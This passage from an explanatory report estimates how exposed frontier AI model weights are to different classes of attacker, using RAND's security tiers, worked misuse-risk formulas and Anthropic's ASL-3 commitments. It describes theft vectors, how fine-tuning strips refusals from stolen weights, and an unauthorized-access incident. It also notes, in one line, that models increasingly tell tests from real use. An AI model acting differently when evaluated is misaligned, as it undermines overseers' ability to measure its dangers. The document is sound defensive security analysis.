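# Judging the exposure of a frontier AI model separately for each class of attacker

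## Exposure, attacker classes and security levels

The exposure of an AI model is the probability that a given kind of attacker has access to it without its safeguards, through theft or some other route. This probability can differ enormously between kinds of attacker. Suppose a company has trained a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and its security can stop a crime syndicate with ten experienced hackers and a million dollars from stealing it. A top state intelligence service might assign a thousand people to the theft for years, and the company did not design its defences to withstand an attack of that size.

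A risk assessor can sort possible attackers into classes, meaning groups with similar resources, aims and skills, and judge the model's exposure to each class separately. A single verdict for all attackers will be wrong about some of them. Suppose a model is secure against a criminal syndicate but probably not against a state intelligence service. Calling it "secure" would overlook the state, which may already be running a copy, while calling it "stolen" would wrongly suggest that it is also exposed to lone actors who could never have got near the servers.

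The example is close to real practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, some developers commit to protecting their models against crime syndicates and insiders, while research suggests AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Other developers have made no public security commitment.

### What a thief gets

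A thief would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In a large model they fill terabytes of storage. The American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs far less. The thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to generate answers. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

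A thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines avoids the safeguards that the developer keeps outside the weights: the filters that block dangerous requests, the staff and software that watch for suspicious use, and the power to close an account. The stolen copy still has the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, because that is part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many limits on content and use are trained into the model in this way. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and a short round of training on harmful examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo the refusals.

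This is a familiar weakness of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Theft gives a closed model the same weakness, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that closed models are more capable on average and that a thief has none of the legal, commercial or reputational worries that restrain a company. The developer also cannot recall or repair the stolen copy.

### Five attackers and five levels of protection

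RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scheme for grading attackers who try to steal a model's weights. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers in the tier with the same number. The last column below applies the scheme to a model whose developer has reached SL3.

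| Tier | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Planning assumption for a model at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Withheld |
| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Withheld |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have far less) | Up to $1 million | Probably withheld |
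| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people in varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Exposed |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the very best services | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | Exposed |

Attacker classes differ in their capabilities as well as in money and headcount. An OC4 operation can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. An OC5 operation also has expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, and access that a state has built up over decades.

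The tiers also grade operations, and one organisation can run operations in several tiers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. To judge whether a state will use its full capability against a particular model, an assessor therefore has to guess how badly the state wants that model.

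To work out what each level must defend against, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others range from bribery and tampering with suppliers' equipment to armed break-in and military takeover. Experts then helped to score each vector's chance of success for each tier, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), with each step covering 20 percentage points.

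| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of flaws unknown to the software's makers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The scores also reflect how willing the attacker is to use the method, given its costs and risks. They are therefore not the chances of stealing a model, and multiplying them together does not give the probability that a well-defended laboratory loses its model.

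The scores are mainly used to decide which security level each defence belongs to. A measure against a vector is introduced at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for the three lower tiers, so under this method a company aiming for SL3 has no reason to defend against it, even though a top intelligence service has a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding against the average firm. Nine vectors in the full score table follow this pattern (RAND's text counts eight), and they are a large part of why a model that is secure against a crime syndicate can still be vulnerable to a state.

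Higher levels also offer weaker assurance against the attackers they target. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services, and an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most of their top-priority operations. The requirements grow quickly, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights, except in production use, sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Work on it has since begun, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to stop the same thousand-person, billion-dollar operation. *AI Security Priorities* still counts defence against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

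A security level therefore implies a separate exposure for each class of attacker, low for classes up to the tier that the level stops and high for those above it. The entries in the table are shorthand for probabilities, and "withheld" never means zero. A class with many members who keep trying is more likely to succeed than the odds of one attempt suggest. If a single operation had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

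The list also holds only if the developer has actually reached the level. Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for a weakness elsewhere, and one forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server can let an attacker bypass the other defenses.

The entries for the lower tiers are better supported than those for the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do and what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed sharply about the higher tiers. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Treating a model at SL3 as exposed to the top services is a cautious choice between those views.

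### The ordering assumption

In the last column of the first table, the entries change only once, from "withheld" to "exposed", because RAND defines each tier to include all the capacities of the tiers below it. A stronger attacker can therefore steal anything a weaker one can. If e₁ to e₅ are the exposures to each tier, the assumption is that e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₄ ≤ e₅. The experts' scores fit this assumption, since each tier scores at least as high as the tiers below it on all 38 vectors.

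Under this assumption, an assessor can describe a model's exposure by naming the lowest tier of attacker able to get the weights, and can apply evidence about one class to others. If a criminal gang turned out to have the weights, for example, the assessor would have to count every capable state as able to get them.

Insiders fit badly into this order. A researcher with access to the weights may have no budget, team or hacking skill, which by resources alone would put him in OC1, but he is already inside defences that might stop a hundred professionals. RAND places insiders in OC3 with the syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, so the class of a lone actor with a grievance may depend on where he works. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but it is poor evidence that a disgruntled employee and a ten-person gang have similar chances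 of success. The scores can't show whether they do, because the score for each vector represents whichever OC3 attacker is best at it.

Contractors and luck can also upset the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it to only about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that members of a private Discord group were using it the same day. One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group combined his access with a guess about where the model was running, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used the model continuously since that day, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

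The unauthorized users reached Mythos through a vendor's systems, and no report describes anyone copying the weights. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Still, a handful of hobbyists were able to use a model that Anthropic meant to keep from far stronger attackers.

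In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, concluded that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. This takes the ordering assumption too far, because the assumption concerns what a stronger attacker could do, not what it has done. The forum's success depended on one contractor and one good guess, so it is little evidence of whether a Chinese service tried, or found another way in.

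### Access, intent and capacity

Possession of a model does no harm by itself, so to estimate misuse risk, evaluators must separately assess access (who can get the model), intent (who wants to do harm with it) and capacity (who has the staff, equipment and computing power to do it). They then combine the three assessments for each class of attacker.

RAND's tiers rank attackers by their ability to break into a company, and that ranking need not match a ranking by any other ability. A highly skilled hacking unit may have no biologists, while a small group with a trained microbiologist and a laboratory may be unable to get past a company's login page.

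The difference matters most when the people a model would help are also the least able to steal it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and found this argument in Google DeepMind's policy. The company reasons that actors with low to medium resources would probably gain the most help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level.

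Few of the policies are as careful. Many describe an attacker only by skill or education, such as a "novice" or someone with a PhD, and several, including Nvidia's and Cohere's, describe no attacker at all. Zhang proposes a fuller profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six describe the attacker's means, so an assessor would still have to ask what the attacker wants.

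The classes of attacker have different aims. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee suggests that a state might steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, or remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance and weapons work. Activists might publish the weights on principle, which he thinks a state would be unlikely to do because it would be admitting to the theft. Neither has the aims of a terrorist who wants mass casualties, so an assessor who assumes that every holder of the weights has a terrorist's motives will overstate the danger from states.

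An attacker's capacity depends on what he has stolen and what he plans to do with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it. Stolen weights take far fewer resources to use, because the expensive training is already done. But an attacker planning a physical attack would still need the laboratory, materials and people to carry it out.

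### No confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. However, RAND points to a Meta model in 2023 and, less certainly, one from the French company Mistral in 2024 as leading models whose weights leaked permanently. A leak onto the internet exposes a model to every class of attacker at once, unlike a copy held secretly by a state service.

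The lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence that criminals and activists have not stolen a frontier model than that states have not. An activist who had one would probably publish it, and a gang would look for a buyer or a ransom, so the theft would tend to become known. A state would have strong reasons to keep it secret. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not a top intelligence service had stolen a model.

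Treating a model as exposed to such a service is therefore a planning assumption. It means that the developer's defences give no good reason to rule out a theft, whether or not one has happened.

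## A worked estimate for a model that states could steal and criminals could not

Once an assessor has given each class of attacker its own exposure, the next step is to estimate how much harm each class would add. Only the added harm counts, because some attacks would succeed without the model. For one class, the expected number of extra successful attacks in a year is:

E × N × (a₁s₁ − a₀s₀)

E is the class's exposure, N is the number of groups in the class, a is the chance that one group attempts the attack in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without it.

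Inside the brackets, a₁s₁ is one group's yearly chance of carrying out a successful attack with the model and a₀s₀ is its chance without it, so the difference is what the model adds. Multiplying by N gives the extra attacks if every group in the class had the model, and multiplying by E allows for the chance that they don't. The assessor then multiplies by the average damage of an attack and adds up the results for all the classes.

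An attacker without the stolen model still has textbooks, search engines and any other AI model he can get, so a theft adds less harm once a freely available model can do nearly as much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer tested whether the model gave novices more help towards a biological weapon than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, already did. Zhang warns that such baselines are often hard to establish, and two assessors who pick different ones will get different answers from the same data.

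If having the model does not change how often groups try, the expression in brackets simplifies to a × (s₁ − s₀), the attempt rate times the gain in success. The examples below start from that assumption.

### A mass-casualty weapon

The example is again a model that could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, and that top states could probably steal but criminals could not. The estimate covers two classes of attacker, top states and small groups such as terrorist cells. Every number in the table is invented.

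| Input (all invented) | Top states | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, E | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Number of groups, N | 5 | 200 |
| Yearly chance that a group attempts the attack, a | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Gain in chance of success, s₁ − s₀ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Extra successful attacks per year** | **0.0001** | **0.002** |

The expected number of groups holding the model is four in both classes (0.8 × 5 for states and 0.02 × 200 for small groups). A small group is a hundred times more likely than a state to attempt the attack but gains only a fifth as much from the model, so the small groups add twenty times as many successful attacks.

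The total is 0.0021 extra attacks a year, or about one every 480 years. An assessor who counted the model as released to everyone would set both exposures to 1 and get about 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade, nearly fifty times as many. An assessor who counted it as secure would get zero.

### When the stolen copy spreads

So far we have assumed that states keep their copies to themselves. Suppose instead that, once states have the model, there is a 0.1 chance (also invented) that it reaches the small groups through a leak, a second theft or a deliberate gift.

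A small group now goes without the model only if both routes fail. Its own attempt at theft fails with probability 0.98. The route through a state fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The group's exposure is therefore 1 − 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.098, almost five times what it was, and the total rises to about 0.0099 extra attacks a year, or one a century. In general, if L is the chance of onward spread:

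New exposure of small groups = 1 − (1 − E of small groups) × (1 − E of states × L)

State theft now accounts for about four fifths of the total. Leaked copies contribute about 0.0078, while the states' own attacks still contribute 0.0001. Leakage contributes more than the states' own attacks once L passes roughly 0.13 per cent, and more than the small groups' own thefts once L passes about 2.6 per cent. For this kind of weapon, then, an assessor should worry more about how well a state would guard its copy of the model than about what the state would do with it.

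The calculation treats state theft as a single event with one chance of leaking. If five states stole the model independently, and each copy had its own 10 per cent chance of escaping, the small groups' exposure would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.92⁵, or about 0.35, and the total would more than triple to 0.035. Delay would lower the total, because a copy that leaks three years after the theft may give its new owners little they could not already get from an open-weight model.

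*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports the views of cybersecurity experts and forecasters on releasing a powerful hacking model only through a controlled service. Many feared that sophisticated attackers would steal the weights anyway, strip out the safety measures and sell the resulting exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Buyers would get much of the uplift without ever holding the model, so L has to cover the spread of the model's capabilities as well as the spread of its files.

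### The same model in cyber operations

Now suppose the attackers use the model to break into computer systems. Exposure and the number of groups stay the same, but states and criminals both hack routinely, so let every group make one serious attempt a year (a = 1). Let the model raise a state's chance of success by 0.2 and a small group's by 0.1. These figures are invented too.

States then add 0.8 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.8 successful attacks a year, and small groups add 0.02 × 200 × 0.1 = 0.4. The states' share of the total rises from about 5 per cent to two thirds, although the model and its security are the same. Most of the change comes from the attempt rate, because states almost never try to cause mass deaths in the first example but attack as often as anyone else in this one.

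In the cyber example, the same 0.1 chance of onward spread raises the small groups' contribution from 0.4 to about 2. Leaked copies then contribute about twice as much as the states' own operations, compared with nearly eighty times as much in the weapons example. If a developer were sure that states' copies would never spread, it could almost ignore direct use by states for mass-casualty weapons, but not for cyber operations.

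The total of 1.2 attacks a year is an expected count, so it can exceed 1. If attacks happened independently, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 70 per cent. For totals as small as 0.0021, the count and the probability are almost identical. Real hacking groups attack far more than once a year, so for them the variable *a* becomes the number of attempts per year.

### Damage per attack

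Counting attacks treats them all as equally bad. In the weapons example, small groups cause twenty times as many extra attacks as states, so states are the larger danger if their average attack does more than twenty times as much damage. If a small group's attack kills 1,000 people and a state's kills 100,000 (both figures are invented), small groups add two expected deaths a year and states add ten, which means states account for more than 80 per cent of the added deaths from about 5 per cent of the added attacks.

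Average damage is hard to estimate because a few enormous events can dominate it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two computer worms launched by states in 2017 did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, and that worst-case versions could have done about $100 billion. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the death toll of an engineered epidemic at 100,000 to 10 million. The total is proportional to the damage figure, so a hundredfold range in damage gives at least a hundredfold range in the total.

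### Published estimates that separate attackers

Researchers have built estimates from much the same components, but none of those described here treats exposure to a stolen model separately for each class of attacker.

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone actor or a group of up to five starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti splits potential attackers by education and compares the present with a future in which AI can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

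| Righetti's central estimates | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, now → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a year, per million of those able, now → with AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti estimates the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent at present and 1.0 per cent with AI, after allowing for the chance that the authorities stop an attack or that a released virus fails to spread. The ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent for the present and 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1 per cent for the present and 0.6 per cent with AI.

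Multiplying the rows of the table together shows who would make the attempts. Biology PhDs account for about half of them now and about a tenth with AI help, which moves the danger towards people with less training.

The examples above assumed that AI doesn't change attempt rates, but Righetti also has it doubling the rate for everyone except the PhDs. Suppose that the model raises a small group's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 and doubles its attempt rate from 0.05 to 0.1. The expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0015 instead of 0.0005, so the small groups' contribution triples. When attempt rates change, the assessor needs to know the starting chance of success as well as the gain.

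Righetti's scenario assumes that developers take no further precautions, which amounts to setting exposure to 1, and implies about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The invented exposure of 0.02 for small groups would reduce that to 240, or to about 1,200 if onward spread is included. Righetti leaves out state weapons programmes, so a full estimate would need a separate term for them.

Halstead and Righetti include states in their study of worms that destroy or encrypt data. Worms are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The study classes attackers by the highest of RAND's five tiers of operation that each can carry out. It examines how the risk would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an "elite exploit", one that can take control of more than 10 million machines without the victims clicking on anything. For each class, Halstead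 and Righetti and their survey respondents estimate the probability that at least one member would launch such a worm in a given year if able to.

| Highest tier | Estimated number of actors | At least one willing: authors | Median of experts | Median of superforecasters | Able to write an elite exploit now (authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2 | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% |
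| OC3 | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| OC4 | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% |
| OC5 | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% |

The willingness columns give figures for whole classes, so they combine the number of actors with how aggressive each one is. If a million hobbyists act independently, a 99 per cent yearly chance that at least one is willing means a chance of about one in 217,000 for each. A 3 per cent chance across five top states means about one in 165 for each. On Halstead and Righetti's figures, a single top state is therefore over a thousand times more willing than a single hobbyist, although top states as a class have a much lower willingness figure. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better, so the formula above includes one.

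With the AI advance, the median expert among their respondents put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 per cent, about three and a half times the figure without the advance. The median superforecaster said 15 per cent, a threefold rise. Respondents agreed more about this total risk than about which attackers would be responsible, a question on which authors, experts and superforecasters differed substantially.

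That disagreement makes little difference for a model that anyone can download, but it could decide the whole estimate for a closed one. Security that stops criminals removes most of the danger if most of it comes from lone hackers, but very little if most of it comes from states.

SaferAI, another research organisation, has built nine risk models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. It estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. In these models, AI can therefore bring in new attackers, whereas the examples above hold N fixed. The companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sets out the general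 method, which combines written scenarios with numerical estimates.

### Which inputs anyone can measure

Researchers can test the gain in success more directly than the other inputs. In an uplift trial, they give one group the model and another group an alternative, then compare the results. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such trials are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, presumably because reliable estimates of the overall risk are lacking.

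Even so, the trials measure the gain crudely. Beam's developer ran its trial with 20 people, who wrote plans for reconstructing a virus but did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Small gains are especially hard to detect, and a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 1 to 2 per cent with the usual reliability. The gain in the weapons example was also only 0.01, yet it produced most of the risk.

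The measurements can also miss dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A new model can also make an old measurement worthless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, a model from later the same year, did so 181 times (Halstead and Righetti).

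A company can partly test its exposure by hiring professional hackers to attack its systems, which gives some evidence about criminals. It cannot hire a thousand-person intelligence operation, so its figure for top states will rest on expert opinion. State groups are easy to count, but the number of other groups is uncertain; the figures in the worm study came from a small survey.

Attempt rates are mostly guesses. For top states, Halstead and Righetti start from one destructive worm in 26 years, which suggests a rate of about 4 per cent a year for the class, but one more case would double it. The rate in the weapons example is even harder to estimate, because 0.0005 a year for each of five states means one attempt every 400 years, and no historical record is long enough to distinguish that from one every 4,000. The chance of onward spread is no better known, although it affects the total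 more than anything the states do themselves.

Later events may not settle the matter either. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds that cybercrime data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, even in hindsight.

### Errors that move together

Errors in the risk estimates for different classes often won't cancel out, because the same mistake affects several classes at once. If a model is less useful in a real laboratory than on paper, the estimated gain is too high for every class that would need a laboratory, and if the developer has overlooked a hole in its security, every exposure estimate is too low. Adding more classes does little to reduce such errors, and the range around the total should be wide enough to allow for them.

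Links between inputs can also change the estimate itself. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to give small groups no gain or a gain of 0.02. Suppose also that thieves try harder to get a more useful model, so exposure is 0.01 if the model gives no gain and 0.03 if it does. The average gain is then 0.01 and the average exposure is 0.02, as in the weapons example. Multiplying these averages gives 0.0002, but working through the two cases separately gives ½ × 0.01 × 0 + ½ × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0003, which is 50% higher.

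A Bayesian network can keep track of such links. It is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks for AI cyber risk. A single variable for the model's true ability could then influence exposure, attempts and success together. This would make the estimate more complex, however, and Halstead and Righetti favour simple models, partly because each added parameter brings more chances of correlation and more choices that outsiders will struggle to check.

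### Does the arithmetic give false precision?

A critic could fairly say that a figure such as 0.0021 looks like a measurement but is a combination of guesses. Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can convey more confidence than the evidence warrants and that people may give them too much weight. Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, reached very different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism.

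But an assessment without numbers still relies on guesses. Someone who calls a model "secure" is in effect assuming that every exposure is zero. Writing the assumptions down lets other people find the one they disagree with. SaferAI makes this case in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, comparing its own first estimates with WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents. It expects the early figures to be imperfect but hopes that specific disagreements about them will lead to better ones.

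The reply works better for comparisons than for absolute levels. The total of 0.0021 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But cutting the small groups' exposure from 1 to 0.02 reduces their contribution fiftyfold whatever their number, attempt rate and gain in success, because those inputs cancel in the comparison. The finding that leakage outweighs the states' own attacks is also fairly robust, since it holds in the weapons example for any chance of spread above about one in 800. The states' small share of the total is less robust. If their attempt rate were 0.01 instead of 0.0005, which is still only one attempt per state per century, their contribution would match that of the small groups.

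Another criticism is that the formula multiplies fixed rates. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader asked whether attacks might increase suddenly once they became very profitable, and whether defenders who were losing money would then improve their defences. The formula captures neither effect. Halstead and Righetti avoid part of the problem by estimating only the damage from the first major worm, since that attack could prompt better security or inspire imitators. The same restriction would suit the cyber example here, where the model adds more than one attack a year, but it would change almost nothing in the weapons example, where the model adds one attack in centuries.

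Schuett, Williams and colleagues, commenting on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advised against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit. They wanted the guidance to allow thresholds based on a model's capabilities and safeguards. That is sound advice for an estimate whose total could be off by a factor of a hundred. A developer could still use the estimate to choose between precautions, for instance by asking whether another year of security work would lower the small groups' exposure by more than a state's leak would raise it.

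## Anthropic's security standard: which attackers it is built to stop

The examples above used invented exposures. An assessor can make better guesses by starting from what a developer promises about its security and then looking for evidence that it keeps the promise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good subject because it has published a list of the attackers it commits to stopping and those it doesn't. The list is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable.

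The policy grades protection in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 every Claude model had ASL-2 protection, under which Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and defended the weights against opportunistic theft. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it considered suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". Anthropic adopted the stronger protection as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it.

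ASL-3 combines deployment measures with security controls. The deployment measures aim to stop people who use Claude through Anthropic's own service from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, which protect the weights from theft.

### Attackers inside and outside the standard

Under ASL-3 security, Anthropic is supposed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table follows the policy's 2025 wording. A critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reproduces much of that wording.

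| Attacker | ASL-3 security |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations | Covers |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covers |
| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Covers |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Covers |
| Sophisticated insiders | Excludes |
| Insiders working for a state or under its pressure | Excludes |
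| State programmes using novel attack chains | Excludes |

The standard covers state-backed groups that try the same known tricks on thousands of companies, but not those that build a new attack for Anthropic alone, for example by combining several software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A state that wants the weights badly enough can choose a method the standard doesn't cover.

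ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 because both are meant to stop organised crime. But RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well, whereas ASL-3 does not cover the insiders best placed to steal. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

An excluded attacker still faces defences. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes the plans for reaching ASL-3 that the company published in October 2024. These cover staff training on insider risk, simulated insider attacks, fake weights as bait for intruders and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. When it adopted the standard, the company also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. So an assessor shouldn't automatically set the exposure to excluded attackers at 1, but Anthropic offers no assurance that would justify a low figure either.

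### The amendment of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, the same month that ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders in what it calls a minor revision. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Before the amendment, the standard excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and acting for a state. It now excludes insiders who meet either condition. It therefore no longer covers a skilled engineer with a grudge and no foreign backers, or a junior employee whose family a foreign state has threatened.

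How many people this affects depends on what "sophisticated" means. The policy commits Anthropic to robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defines as the risk from insiders who have no lasting or temporary access to systems that process the weights. Because this definition depends only on access, it excludes even an employee of modest skill who is allowed to log in to such a system for one afternoon. Employees with that access are the ones who could most easily copy the weights.

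Anthropic had a practical reason to limit its promise, because researchers and engineers need access to do their jobs and a company can't easily defend itself against everyone it trusts. But the exclusion also affects the risk from attackers who never go near the company, because an employee who took the weights on principle might publish them, giving them to every class of attacker. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance that an insider steals the weights and an even chance that he then publishes them. The small groups' exposure in the earlier weapons example would rise from 0.02 to about 0.025, even if those groups got no better at hacking.

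### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models partly on computers owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some people at those companies can reach the machines that hold the weights, and all three have their own AI businesses. Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether the standard covers these people.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the standard covers attackers inside the companies that supply Anthropic's computers, because the policy covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for suppliers. On this reading, Anthropic has promised to withstand an espionage team at Google or Amazon, and probably can't, because the team's colleagues control the hardware.

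Other parts of the policy somewhat support this reading. The policy requires Anthropic to document how a model meets the standard even when it runs in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The older ASL-2 standard also covers suppliers and the workforce under separate headings, which suggests that a supplier's employee isn't an insider in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic's side replied that the policy leaves this threat out, citing the amendment of 14 May. On its reading, someone who can reach the weights through a cloud provider's infrastructure has authorised access to them and is therefore a sophisticated insider, regardless of employer. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders.

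Critics found the consequences odd. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would both count as insiders at a competitor, as would hundreds of other people with the opportunity to take the weights and perhaps a motive. One critic inferred that Anthropic might not regard it as a security incident if Nadella downloaded Claude to his own computer. Nothing in the policy goes that far, since leaving a theft outside the standard doesn't imply that the theft would be acceptable.

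The definition of basic insider risk supports Anthropic's position because it depends on access to the systems. But the clause on partners' environments would have little purpose if everyone working in those environments fell outside the standard, which supports the critics. Someone who read the list without the footnote would probably agree with the critics.

The answer matters a great deal for compliance, because on one reading Anthropic is probably breaking a promise and on the other it never made one. It matters much less for exposure, because neither reading gives any reason to think that the weights are safe from a cloud provider's privileged staff. An assessor should treat these staff as a separate class. A rival company would be more likely to want the weights for its own research than for a weapon, and it would have strong legal and commercial reasons to keep its copy secret. The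 larger worry is that a state could recruit someone on the provider's staff to reach the weights without going through Anthropic's offices or employees.

### The August 2026 appendix on weight security

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and began publishing regular Risk Reports on its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected Anthropic's models to keep ASL-3 protections under the new version. The rewrite also added recommendations for the whole industry, some stricter than ASL-3.

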